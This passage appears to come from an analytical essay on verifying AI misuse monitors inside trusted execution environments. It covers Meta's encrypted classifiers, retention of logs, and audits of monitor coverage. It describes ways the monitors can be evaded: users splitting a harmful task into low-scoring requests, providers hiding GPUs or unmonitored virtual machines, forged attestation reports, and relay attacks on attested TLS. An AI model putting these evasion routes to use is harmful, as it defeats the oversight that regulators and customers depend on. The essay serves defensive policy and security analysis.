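In Meta's system, the model may refuse a dangerous request, and a separate classifier inside the TEE may block an exchange that the model would have answered. The user receives an encrypted refusal, and Meta's other systems don't have access to the request or the classifier's verdict. Christakis and Swire name Llama Guard 2 as one of the classifiers, citing a Meta post about its older Llama 3 models. Incognito Chat now uses a newer model, Muse Spark, so the classifiers may have changed too.

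They also say that the system can temporarily block users who keep trying to get around its safeguards, without letting Meta see the conversation. This requires a record of earlier attempts. If the TEE deletes each request after handling it, the count of attempts presumably lasts only for the current chat or is stored on the user's phone, and a determined user might reset it by starting again.

People at Meta can read an exchange only if the user chooses to report it. This helps when the model gives someone a harmful answer they did not want, but not when someone asks for help with a weapon and gets it, since that person has no reason to report the exchange.

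A sealed monitor is also harder to improve. Meta sets the threshold but does not see the individual refusals or the dangerous requests that the classifier missed. It has to estimate the error rate from tests, which may not resemble what people actually ask. Christakis and Swire expect Meta to rely on other training data and on exchanges that users report. Attested testing, described earlier, would be more valuable here than in an ordinary service, because nobody can check the monitor against live traffic.

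The provider may also be under less pressure to fix the problem. In recent lawsuits against chatbot companies, the plaintiffs argue that the provider knew, or should have known, about a danger. Monitoring conversations more carefully creates more evidence of what the provider knew, and a provider that cannot read them avoids much of that evidence. Plaintiffs can still argue that it should have known, but Christakis and Swire think accountability will have to move to the design stage, when the provider decides what its classifiers block. A public log of the classifier's hash and threshold would help outsiders hold the provider to that decision.

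### Why encrypted logs are not zero retention

Suppose a monitor gives each request a risk score between 0 and 1 and raises a flag at 0.8. Someone planning a cyberattack splits the work into five requests over ten days, and each scores 0.2. A monitor that added up the scores would reach 1.0 and raise a flag. Under zero data retention, the monitor keeps no earlier scores, so it evaluates each request separately and raises no flag.

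The monitor could keep a much smaller record by storing the running total and discarding the text, but a reviewer who saw only the number 1.0 could not tell whether the flag was a mistake. The monitor would also have to link the five requests to the same person, which Apple's relay and single-use credentials are supposed to prevent anyone from doing. A similar service with long-term monitoring would have to give each user a pseudonym that only the program inside the TEE could read.

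A provider could instead store whole conversations encrypted and let only the agreed monitor decrypt them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe doing this with a key management service, which releases a key only to a program with an acceptable attestation report. The monitor would then decrypt a few weeks of traffic, compare sessions, report what the rules allow, and discard its decrypted copy. The jointly signed monitoring plans discussed earlier rely on this kind of encrypted storage.

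This may be a good compromise, but calling it zero retention is misleading because the provider still holds the customer's text after answering the request, and text that is unreadable today can become readable later.

For example, whoever controls the list of approved programs could add one next month that reads everything already in the log. Under true zero retention, a bad new version could read only the conversations that took place after it started. A newly discovered flaw in the chip could also expose the key to a month of old conversations, or a court might order whoever controls the key to decrypt them. In *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, Barczentewicz warns that intimate fragments of millions of people's conversations could come to light, and mentions the New York Times's litigation against OpenAI.

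Deletion is also hard to prove. Attestation can show that a program issued a command to delete a file, but a dishonest host may have copied the encrypted file first. The only convincing way to delete the file is to destroy every copy of its key. Apple can do this at each restart because its servers do not need the old data. A monitor that compares 30 days of conversations needs a key that survives restarts. It could use a new key for each day's logs and destroy each key after 30 days, but customers would need evidence that the key service destroyed each key and kept no backup.

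Customers who control the keys are in a stronger position because they can cut off access themselves. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards offers this option. Anthropic can then accurately say that it does not store those logs, although someone else still does. Regulators might like this arrangement less, because a customer who misuses the model can destroy the evidence.

The choice depends largely on what the customer fears. A bank that mainly wants to stop the provider's staff from browsing its prompts might accept encrypted logs, particularly if it holds the keys. Palantir wanted a promise that Anthropic could never revoke. Encrypted logs give much weaker protection against a future change of policy than deletion does, because a new policy cannot expose text that no longer exists.

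### The objection to TEEs for private messages

De Alfaro, Fábrega and colleagues point out in *AI Assistants* that WhatsApp, Apple and Samsung have all added AI assistants to products that use end-to-end encryption, where only the devices of the people in a conversation hold the keys. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, objects to the idea that a TEE on a company's server makes such features safe. Writing for the group in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) note that end-to-end encryption helps provide a mathematical guarantee that the company cannot read people's messages. They are less concerned about AI features that run entirely on the phone. But some features need a server, and they do not accept that TEEs resolve the conflict this creates with end-to-end encryption.

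Other critics have explained why a TEE provides a weaker guarantee than end-to-end encryption. In a conference presentation, Knodel says that end-to-end encryption relies on mathematical problems while TEEs rely on hardware design, and recommends processing messages on the user's device whenever possible. In *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, the technologist dkg calls the foundations of confidential cloud computing shaky, especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta. This is a serious concern because the hardware is supposed to protect users' messages from Meta, which runs the data centers.

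Feisty Duck's *Messaging encryption has come a long way but falls short* objects that off-device AI shares messages with someone other than the intended recipient, and that nobody can reliably verify Meta's privacy claims. The second objection is somewhat too strong, since Meta has allowed outside audits and gives researchers its binaries. But without reproducible builds, outsiders could confirm only part of what Meta says.

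The best reply is that a large AI model cannot run on a phone, so its users have to send their text to a server. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier explains that the server generally needs this text unencrypted, but that a TEE separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it. Christakis and Swire concede that this is not end-to-end encryption, but call it the closest functional equivalent currently available for a service that needs a server. The usual alternative is a company that can read all the text and promises not to misuse it. Barczentewicz adds that people who do not feel safe asking a chatbot about a worrying symptom may not ask at all.

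This reply is convincing for chatbots, because the user is already writing to a program on a company's server and the TEE reduces the number of people who can read the conversation. It is much less convincing for messages between people, which no company server needed to read before. If one member of a group chat asks for a summary, the feature also sends the other members' messages to the server, though those members may never have agreed to this. The EFF says that AI features must not reduce the existing security of encrypted conversations, and that users need an accessible way to disable AI access.

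In a chatbot service, a misuse monitor inside a TEE can replace company systems and staff who would otherwise have access to the text. But in a private chat between two people, it would add a system that reads their messages, even if the company could prove that it kept nothing.

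## Whether any traffic goes around the monitor

A bank that buys an AI service can have its software check the attestation at the start of every session and refuse to send anything if the check fails. The bank doesn't need to know about the provider's other machines. A regulator has a harder job because it wants to know that the monitor reads everyone's traffic, including that of people who would rather avoid it. Someone planning a cyberattack won't report that their session had no monitor, and a favored client that negotiated an exemption won't check for one. The provider probably doesn't want the regulator to find out about unmonitored sessions either.

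An attestation report does little to show whether traffic goes around the monitor, because it describes a single deployment. As Gloria Z points out, the hypervisor on the same server could start a second confidential virtual machine that uses another model or skips the monitor. The hardware isolates the two machines from each other, so the attested one cannot report that the other exists. A provider could also run the unmonitored service on an ordinary server that produces no attestation.

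### The hidden one percent

Gloria Z wrote about this problem during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose proposed AI treaty includes a "strict threshold" of 10²⁴ operations. Suppose a data center has 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the operator secretly uses 1 percent of them for something else:

100 GPUs × 10¹⁵ operations per second = 10¹⁷ operations per second

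10²⁴ operations ÷ 10¹⁷ operations per second = 10⁷ seconds ≈ 116 days

The post rounds this to about 100 days and calls it a rough estimate. Real workloads rarely run a GPU at full speed, so the actual time would probably be longer. Still, the other 9,900 GPUs could send valid reports the whole time.

A treaty inspector can tolerate some hidden computing if there is too little of it to train a dangerous model. A regulator checking a misuse monitor can tolerate much less, because a person who wants help with a weapon may need only a few dozen unmonitored answers. Suppose each hidden GPU generates 1,000 tokens per second across all its users, and a typical answer has 500 tokens. The 100 GPUs would then generate about 17 million unmonitored answers a day. Even one server with eight GPUs, or 0.08 percent of the data center, would generate about 1.4 million.

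The provider also chooses which traffic to hide. If a regulator verifies 99.9 percent of the hardware, the remaining 0.1 percent could be serving the customers the regulator worries about.

Anyone making a coverage claim also has to specify whose traffic it includes. Google's cloud also serves Anthropic's Claude models, and *Beyond Training* describes the abuse-monitoring terms that Google sets for some of them. A claim about Anthropic's own servers would leave that traffic out. It might also leave out traffic from the company's employees, who often use models before customers can. Nobody can make such a claim about an open model that people run on their own computers.

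### Attestation from every machine

A regulator could require every chip in a provider's data centers to attest that it is running approved software. Each chip signs its reports with its own certified key, so the regulator could match the reports against a list of chips and notice any chip that had not reported. This works only if the list is complete. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts that chip registries will be possible in the near term, partly because so few factories make advanced chips.

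Chips could also prove roughly where they are. A trusted server sends a chip a challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within one millisecond must be less than 150 kilometers away. The same paper cites an estimate that such a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The system could reveal that a provider had moved chips to an undeclared site, but not what software the chips run there.

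Even with a complete list of servers, the provider could run a second virtual machine on one of them. Having the attested virtual machine take control of every GPU in the server would partly address this, because the second one would have only the main processor, which is very slow for this work (the enclave prototype described earlier generated fewer than two tokens per second). The provider could still restart the server with different software between reports, so the regulator would have to request reports often enough to leave no time for running the model unmonitored.

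### Logs of declared work

Many proposals for AI treaties have companies declare what they use their chips for, much as countries declare nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency. A declaration might state that a particular server used model M to produce output Y from data X at a certain time, with hashes in place of the confidential parts. According to Gloria Z, an inspector has to check that the declarations are accurate, that the declared work follows the rules, and that no work was left undeclared. TEEs can help with the first two checks, because the attested software can write the log itself. Gloria Z knows of no settled design for the third.

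An operator can create hidden capacity by overstating the resources its declared jobs need. If it says a job needed ten GPUs when eight were enough, it has two left over. Inspectors can look for this by rerunning a random sample of the declared jobs and comparing the resources they use with what the operator declared.

Billing records can also be checked against the monitor's logs. *Beyond Training* found that all four large providers it examined count the tokens in every request. If a provider billed customers for 1.02 billion tokens in a day and its monitor logged 1 billion, the provider would have to explain the other 20 million. This check would catch gaps caused by carelessness, and it needs no new hardware. But a provider that wanted to cheat could serve a favored client for free or bill that client for something else.

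### Network taps and random checks

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes collecting evidence from the cables, so that the inspector doesn't have to rely on the operator's own records. The design is a MIRI working draft intended for rival countries that expect each other to cheat. It works roughly like this:

1. Simple devices on the cables that connect AI servers to the outside hash all the traffic in both directions. Nobody can reprogram these devices.
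2. The inspector receives only the hashes. The operator keeps the traffic itself, or a way to reproduce it exactly.
3. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the operator loads the matching traffic into a sealed room of computers inside the data center.
4. Each side has its own computers there. They check the traffic against the hashes, run the model again to see whether it gives the same answers, and screen the content for forbidden uses.
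5. The result leaves the room only if both sides' computers agree on it.

An unmonitored conversation would travel over the same cables as a monitored one, so its hash would be in the record. A regulator could use the room to check whether each sampled conversation has a signed record from the monitor. If a fraction f of conversations skip the monitor and the regulator checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

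1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 percent of conversations skip the monitor, a regulator who checks 300 at random has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one in 10,000 skips it, the same chance requires about 30,000 checks. That should be manageable, since Cankaya expects software to screen millions of workloads a day. A few dozen conversations hidden among billions would probably still escape, but a provider that regularly exempted a large client from monitoring would run a serious risk of being caught.

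The draft makes demanding assumptions. Guards and sensors must watch the building continuously, inspectors must examine the cabling, and every cable must have a tap. Nearly all the traffic leaving the servers must also be explainable from the traffic that entered. Cankaya asks readers how feasible this is, because the same cables carry file transfers and administrators' sessions. A hash mismatch could come from cheating, faulty software or a random memory error, so the two sides need an agreed way to find the cause.

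This method also conflicts with zero data retention, because the operator has to keep the traffic until the inspector has chosen a sample. If users encrypt their prompts to a key that only a TEE holds, the operator cannot supply the readable text. Gloria Z suggests repeating the computation in a second confidential virtual machine, but that machine would need the text too. The inspector could reduce the conflict by choosing the sample within minutes, so that the operator could delete everything else. But the inspector could then no longer recheck old traffic with better software, which Cankaya considers an important advantage of the design.

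### Power meters and memory tests

Power and network readings could help inspectors check a company's declarations, since training and answering prompts produce different patterns, but they are much less useful for finding unmonitored conversations. A model uses almost the same power to write an answer whether or not a monitor reads it, so a meter can show only that the data center did more work than the company declared. At about 700 watts each, 100 hidden GPUs would draw 70 kilowatts, compared with 7 megawatts for all 10,000, and ordinary changes in demand could easily hide that amount.

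Gloria Z also describes memory tests. An inspector sends a GPU a quick calculation that uses the weights it is supposed to hold. If the GPU holds a different model, it cannot return the result in time. The test would expose a secret model but not an unmonitored copy of the approved one, because the weights would be the same. An inspector could also test for the monitor's weights, but their presence would not show that every prompt reached the monitor.

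### What is available now

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and *Beyond Training*, both by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, rate how close 40 such mechanisms are to practical use. The ratings most relevant to coverage are these:

| Mechanism | Readiness | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Billing and usage records | Available now | Work the provider leaves out |
| Power readings for a whole site | Available now, but coarse | A small hidden service |
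| Physical inspection | Available now | Changes between visits |
| Chip registry | Near-term | What a registered chip is running |
| TEE attestation of AI answers | Near-term | Machines that never report |
| Signed certificate for each answer | Needs research | Answers sent without one |
| Operation counters built for enforcement | Needs research | The difference between monitored and unmonitored work |
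| Power readings for each request | Speculative | The same difference |

*Beyond Training* rates TEE attestation as near-term because the technology is already on sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* applies the stricter standard that regulators would need, and it relies on sources that predate confidential GPUs being able to work together. Operation counters will take longer. An estimate cited there is 18 months to four years for development, then another four years for the chips to become common.

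*Beyond Training* also rates mechanisms by whom they would stop. Fifteen of its 20 mechanisms already have some commercial basis, but these mostly restrain users. Output filters, which include many misuse monitors, are adequate against the company running the model only if that company has few resources, because a more capable one can run its own servers and turn the filters off. TEE attestation works better against a company with moderate resources, assuming providers build it into their services. None of the 20 mechanisms is adequate against a government that runs the model itself. These ratings are largely one researcher's judgment. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms for readiness and agreed on five.

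### Evaluators inside the company

Inspectors who work inside a company can investigate things that instruments cannot measure. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the coverage of a company's monitors as an example of something that testing a model cannot establish. Apollo is mainly concerned with AI systems misbehaving inside the companies that develop them, but an evaluator could investigate customers' traffic in much the same way.

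Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators place in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

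METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) soon tested these terms. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work." Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

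Redactions are not always this extensive. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, nothing important to its conclusions had been removed from its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But a coverage audit would be especially likely to be redacted, because the auditor would need to know how many chips the company has and what they do. Anthropic lists information about computing among the things it considers commercially sensitive. The public might read that the monitor covers everything without seeing the chip inventory that supports that conclusion.

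OpenAI started a more limited program on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that works at OpenAI for four months and can explain publicly what limited its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review the company's internal alignment tests. Neither plan includes checking whether misuse monitors cover all customers.

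In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers say OpenAI's program falls far short of what the company had promised. In September, Sam Altman had pledged employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the program does not meet that pledge. Restricted access is a serious problem for a coverage audit, because a company that decides which systems an auditor may examine can leave out one that has no monitor.

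### How an auditor could check the wiring

An auditor with broad access could begin by comparing purchase records, the data center's inventory and the list of chips that send attestation reports. Any GPU that appears in only one or two of these needs an explanation. The auditor could then trace the path of a request from the public interface to the servers, looking for rules that send particular customers' requests elsewhere.

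If the provider encrypts its model weights, a key service like the one described earlier for stored conversations can release the key only to machines that run the approved monitor. A server without the monitor then cannot load the model. The key service may therefore be the most useful system to inspect. The auditor can check which measurements it accepts and whether anyone can override it. But the provider trained the model, so it may have an unencrypted copy elsewhere. The auditor would also have to inspect research and training machines, where staff often need direct access to the weights.

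Live tests would show whether the system works as its settings suggest. The auditor could open ordinary accounts, send harmless prompts designed to trigger the monitor, and confirm that the flags arrive. Test accounts cannot reveal a special arrangement for one client, so the auditor could also pick real requests at random from the network equipment at the edge of the data center and ask for the monitor's signed record for each. The odds of finding unmonitored traffic are the same as with the network taps.

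The auditor could also talk to employees. Secretly serving a large client would take engineers to run the machines and salespeople to handle the account, and one of them might mention it. Human auditors are better than attestation at finding undeclared machines, but attestation continues between visits. I expect a regulator would need both, with the auditor establishing the list of machines and those machines then reporting continuously.

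### What the law asks for

Laws on advanced AI barely cover how companies run models after training. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the developer then has to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. But *Beyond Training* notes that the threshold does not count the computing a model uses to answer prompts. The American reporting rules, which the government revoked in 2025, did not count it either, and neither does Britain's emerging code, which is not legally binding. All three relied on companies' own figures for training, with no independent technical check.

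*Beyond Training* concludes that no legal framework yet exists for requiring TEE attestation in a form that protects users' privacy. The EU AI Act's duty on providers to reduce risks is general enough that they could probably submit attestation reports as part of their evidence of compliance, but officials would have to decide for themselves how much the reports prove. The Act's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can use to show that they comply, would be a natural place to set a standard. The Act also applies, with narrow exceptions, to AI systems that companies use internally, so a standard could cover employees' traffic as well as customers'.

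For now, outside access depends mostly on companies' promises. Anthropic says companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's limited program may well satisfy that pledge. A law could go further by requiring that the regulator receive the auditor's full report in confidence, which the British committee is still asking for.

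Privacy law may restrict what a regulator can demand. *Beyond Training* says it is unresolved whether the EU's data protection rules and similar laws allow officials to monitor individual queries in the detail enforcement would need. Checking whether any traffic goes around the monitor could be less intrusive, because a regulator can count requests and match them to the monitor's signed records without reading what anyone wrote.

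## Whose signature the outsider relies on

A regulator may collect attestation reports from every chip in a data center, while a bank checks only the machine that receives its prompts. Both accept a report because a company has certified the key that signed it. If that company is dishonest, or someone has stolen its keys, a report can pass verification even though the monitor it names never ran.

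### Four certificate chains

Suppose a monitor runs in an Intel TDX machine and a customer asks for a report. Intel's software on the machine signs the measurement with an attestation key, and signs the attestation key with a second key, the Provisioning Certification Key. Intel issues a certificate for this second key, which it can do because it knows the secret from which the chip derives the key. The customer then follows the certificates up to Intel's root key.

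On AMD's processors, the chip-specific key described earlier signs the report, and AMD's key distribution service supplies the certificates (Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, *TLS and TEEs*). *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains another option for cloud companies registered with AMD. AMD keeps a secret seed for each company and uses it to make signing keys for that company's machines, so the certificate also identifies the cloud company.

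NVIDIA gives each GPU a unique identity and certifies it. The GPU's report covers its firmware and whether it is in confidential mode, but the monitor's hash is in the main processor's report. NVIDIA also publishes the reference values for its firmware and runs a service that checks GPU reports against them. A customer who uses this service gets the certificate, the reference values and the verdict from the same company.

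On AWS Nitro, the report's signature traces back to Amazon's root certificate instead of the chip maker's. Customers can check the report themselves with that certificate, which Amazon publishes, or have Amazon's key service release a decryption key only to an enclave with the right measurement.

Customers can also check Intel's reports themselves. Intel has discontinued an older attestation service and now supports a method that lets third parties build their own. An Intel orientation guide gives two reasons to build one: some networks cannot reach the internet while they run, and some organizations do not want to outsource trust decisions. Intel still offers the Trust Authority, which Cohere uses for its Intel machines. A customer who runs the check independently no longer has to worry about a break-in at the checking service, but still depends on Intel's certificates.

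### What a dishonest signer could forge

Gloria Z points out that anyone who holds a chip's key, or who can certify a new one, can in principle produce a valid report for any measurement without having the chip. Suppose someone at Intel wanted to help a provider deceive a bank. They could create a key on a laptop, certify it as belonging to a genuine processor, and use it to sign a report containing the published hash of the honest monitor and the hash of their own encryption key. The bank's software would accept the report and encrypt its prompts so that the forger could read them. A public log of approved monitors would not help, because the hash in the report would be an approved one.

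AMD could do the same for its processors. NVIDIA could not forge the monitor's hash, but it could make an unprotected GPU look protected. The operator might then read prompts in the GPU's memory even though the processor's report was genuine. Amazon could forge a report for any Nitro enclave, and it also runs the machines.

No public evidence suggests that any of these companies has signed a false report, and a company caught doing so would risk losing a large business. A government order to sign one is a more plausible danger, because the company might have to obey and keep the order secret. All four companies are American, so one government could compel all of them.

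A thief who has the key from a single chip, rather than the root key, can forge reports only in that chip's name, but that may be enough to do damage. *Move fast, make shit*, a blog post on confidential computing, observes that the cloud company decides which machine handles each job, so it can send a chosen target's job to the compromised machine. A customer who accepts any genuine AMD processor would not notice.

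### When the cloud company is also the root

Amazon's double role is less of a problem if an independent AI provider rents the machines. The customer wants to catch the provider lying about its monitor, and the provider cannot make Amazon's system sign a false measurement. Some known attacks on chips would also require the provider to have physical access to the servers, which Amazon controls. The customer still has to trust Amazon, but Amazon has little reason to hide a logging tool in someone else's monitor.

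If Amazon serves its own AI model on Nitro, the same report is little better than Amazon's word. It can still expose an engineer who installs the wrong software, if the engineer cannot influence the signing system, but not a decision by Amazon's management. Google and Apple can have the same conflict of interest, Google when it serves Gemini on chips it designed and Apple in its original Private Cloud Compute servers, which use chips it makes. Apple's newer machines in Google's data centers use Intel and NVIDIA hardware, so a false report there would need help from another company.

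Many cases fall in between. Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and sell access to its models. They are separate companies, but a regulator might reasonably hesitate to treat a large investor as an independent witness. The regulator should ask who would lose money if the report were publicly exposed as false, and who would lose money if it were true.

### After a flaw or a stolen key

When a chip maker fixes a security flaw, checkers can start refusing reports from the old firmware. According to Sakurai, the attestation keys that sign these reports also change with every update to the chip's trusted computing base. The maker then issues certificates for the new keys, and someone who stole a key through the old flaw cannot use it to sign as the new version.

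TDXdown, an attack published in 2024, let someone who controlled the host infer secrets from software in a TDX machine. Intel responded by strengthening its defenses in version 1.5.06 of the TDX module, the firmware that manages protected machines. The module's security version appears in the attestation report, so a customer can reject machines that lack the change.

BadRAM, an attack published in 2024, let someone who could tamper with a server's memory modules defeat SEV-SNP's protections, including attestation. AMD's updated firmware checks the memory when the server starts and records in the attestation report that the check succeeded. A checker therefore has to look for this record as well as a recent version number, and old checking software would not look for the record.

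Old reports still pass until checkers change their rules. Gloria Z says that checkers should consider unpatched machines insecure as soon as a fix exists. That is the right rule for security, but an operator with thousands of servers needs time to install the update, and a checker that rejects every unpatched server on the first day may shut down the service. Intel lets checkers request its new list of acceptable versions around the day it discloses a flaw, or use the default list, which changes later. A bank that wants to protect its prompts should probably request the early list and accept some interruptions.

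A stolen key is harder to deal with, because the thief can sign a report that contains the newest approved values for that key. The maker has to revoke the key's certificate, which it can't do until someone notices the theft, and checkers have to download the revocation list. Sakurai notes that someone must first report the theft to the maker, which may then take time to act.

The theft also affects old records. Suppose a regulator has kept a year of signed reports showing that a monitor checked each answer, and learns in December that someone stole the key in June. The regulator can no longer trust even the reports dated before June, because the thief could have backdated a forgery and its signature would look valid. If the provider had put a hash of each report in an independent public log the day it was made, the regulator could still rely on those logged before June. A provider that wants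 its monitoring records to count as evidence should therefore log them promptly.

### Connections that end at the wrong machine

A customer can have a genuine report from an up-to-date chip and still send its data to another machine, as the research on attested TLS showed. A TLS connection begins with a handshake in which the two sides agree on keys. In the flawed versions of attested TLS, the server sends its attestation report during this handshake. Van Lare (2026) explains in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the report cannot refer to the key that will encrypt the customer's prompts, because that key does not exist yet.

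*Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) describes the seven methods mentioned earlier for tying the report to the connection. Each method puts a random number from the customer, the server's public key, an early value from the handshake, or some combination of these into the report's free field. ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks, found an attack on each method that presents one machine's report on a connection to another machine.

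The customer might not notice the attack. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes an attacker reading the request while the genuine service still performs the expected computation. In a monitored AI service, the customer could receive a real answer and a real record of the monitor's check after the attacker had copied the prompt. The identity and execution claims would still be true of the genuine machine, but the retention claim would be false.

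How much access an attacker needs depends on the product. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* describes a flaw in Cocos AI, a system for confidential computing on AMD and Intel machines. To exploit it, an attacker must first extract the connection's temporary private key from the protected machine, which requires physical access or another flaw in the hardware. The attack the researchers outline on the method in Meta's system involves no stolen key.

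The flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, compared with 2.5 for TDXdown and 5.3 for BadRAM. Sardar, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, conclude from such scores that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The scores are not a very good guide, though, because TEE.fail, a physical attack that can expose the keys behind Intel's reports, has no score in their comparison. But the researchers also expect ten more entries in the vulnerability database, with preliminary scores as high as 9.8, which is further evidence that the protocol is immature.

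Responses have varied:

| Product or specification | Response in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Acknowledged the flaw in February and published a repair plan. No patch existed when the database entry appeared in March |
| Privasys | Acknowledged the flaw in July |
| Confidential Computing Consortium's test version | Declared vulnerable and archived in July |
| Edgeless Systems' Contrast | Published a security advisory on July 29 |
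| Meta's Private Processing | Not named among the acknowledgements in the researchers' timeline |

Meta announced in September that it was extending Private Processing to its AI glasses (Pogorelec, 2026, *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses*). The Trail of Bits audit of Meta's system did not find the relay attack, and Miladinovic and colleagues point out that the audit did not use formal methods such as ProVerif. The audit was thorough in other ways, so regulators should probably ask for both an audit of this kind and a formal analysis.

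The IETF's working group on attested connections, SEAT, has two competing approaches before it. The researchers propose a repair that ties the report to the handshake's keys, though not to the key that encrypts the prompts. It would change an existing TLS message, which the group's charter forbids. The other approach finishes the handshake first and attests afterwards, when all the keys exist. *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* (Sardar, 2026) argues for this approach and notes that Google, Microsoft and the confidential computing platform SCONE already use it. Sardar also co-wrote a proposal of this type.

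Supporters of attestation during the handshake say it saves a trip across the network. An Edgeless Systems engineer quoted in Sardar's draft found that this hardly matters when the machines are close together. Setting up the connection and producing a report took 140 milliseconds on AMD and 1,020 on Intel, and checking the Intel report took another 340. The trip between such machines took less than two milliseconds, though it would take much longer between continents.

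Attesting afterwards creates a different risk, that the application might start using the connection before the check has finished. Paul Wouters raised this risk, according to the minutes of the IETF's *SEAT* group. Sardar's draft requires customers' software to send nothing confidential until the check is complete. One vulnerable specification was withdrawn in July, but another, *Attestation in TLS/DTLS* (Sheffer et al., 2026), was still being revised in August.

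Van Lare argues that the chips and their signatures are sound, and that only this way of using them has failed. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells a competing design, but the argument is mostly right because the research does not show how to forge a chip's signature. That is little comfort to a customer whose prompt still reaches the wrong machine.

### Depending less on one signer

A customer could ask for evidence about where the chip is. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* notes that a report looks the same whether the server is in a guarded data center or an uncontrolled basement, where an attacker could work on the hardware undisturbed. Intel proposes that the machine's owner sign a statement identifying it, in a format described in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026). The first version of Intel's tool for creating these statements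 extracts the machine identifiers but does not yet sign anything, according to Benny_Intel, a moderator on the company's forum.

Sakurai's system does something similar for Intel, AMD and Arm processors. An organization signs a certificate containing each chip's permanent identifier, and the customer's software checks that the identifier in the attestation report matches. On a TDX machine, this added about 5 milliseconds to the check. A Flashbots design uses a separate security chip, or a virtual version of one, and also gives evidence about the host's software. A signature from that component takes roughly 300 to 550 milliseconds.

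These statements suit a customer whose AI provider rents from an independent cloud. They also make it harder to divert a connection to an attacker's own hardware. But if the AI provider owns the data center, it would be vouching for itself. A regulator could solve that problem by inspecting the machines and signing the chip identifiers itself, which would fit well with the registry it needs for coverage. A dishonest chip maker could still certify a false key under a registered identifier, so the regulator would have to trust the maker.

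Gloria Z suggests using more keys to spread trust over several parties. A confidential AI server often has signatures from two makers already, but each covers a different part of the server, so a customer needs both makers to be honest. To guard against one dishonest maker, a provider could run the monitor on an Intel machine and an AMD machine and accept only verdicts that both machines support.

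Running the monitor on machines from two makers would strengthen the execution claim but weaken the retention claim. Suppose each maker's system has a 2 percent chance of being compromised, independently of the other. To forge a verdict, an attacker must compromise both systems, which has a probability of 0.02² = 0.04 percent. To read the prompts, an attacker needs to compromise only one, because both machines have the text, and the probability that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.98² ≈ 4 percent. A regulator might accept that trade-off, but a customer worried about confidential documents should not.

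Open chip designs would let outsiders check more of the hardware. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs for a root of trust, the small part of a chip that checks firmware and protects keys. Gloria Z notes that some open designs are already in commercial products such as Chromebooks. However, these designs do not cover the much larger processor around them, including the circuits that isolate and encrypt memory. Outsiders also cannot tell from a design whether the factory followed it. An auditor could visit the factory, but then everyone else would have to trust the auditor.

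The maker would still have to certify the keys. Some chips could derive a secret from tiny random variations in their own circuits, a technique called a physically unclonable function, so the maker wouldn't have to insert one and would have no copy to lose. Someone must still record which public key came from which chip, though several parties could watch this and sign the record together.

With zero-knowledge proofs, the outsider doesn't have to trust the chip maker, because the proof is mathematical. The provider would publish a cryptographic commitment to the monitor's weights, then prove that those weights produced a given verdict without revealing them. The obstacle is the slowdown of several orders of magnitude mentioned earlier. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, considers such proofs to require too much computation to be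 practical for models with tens of billions of parameters.

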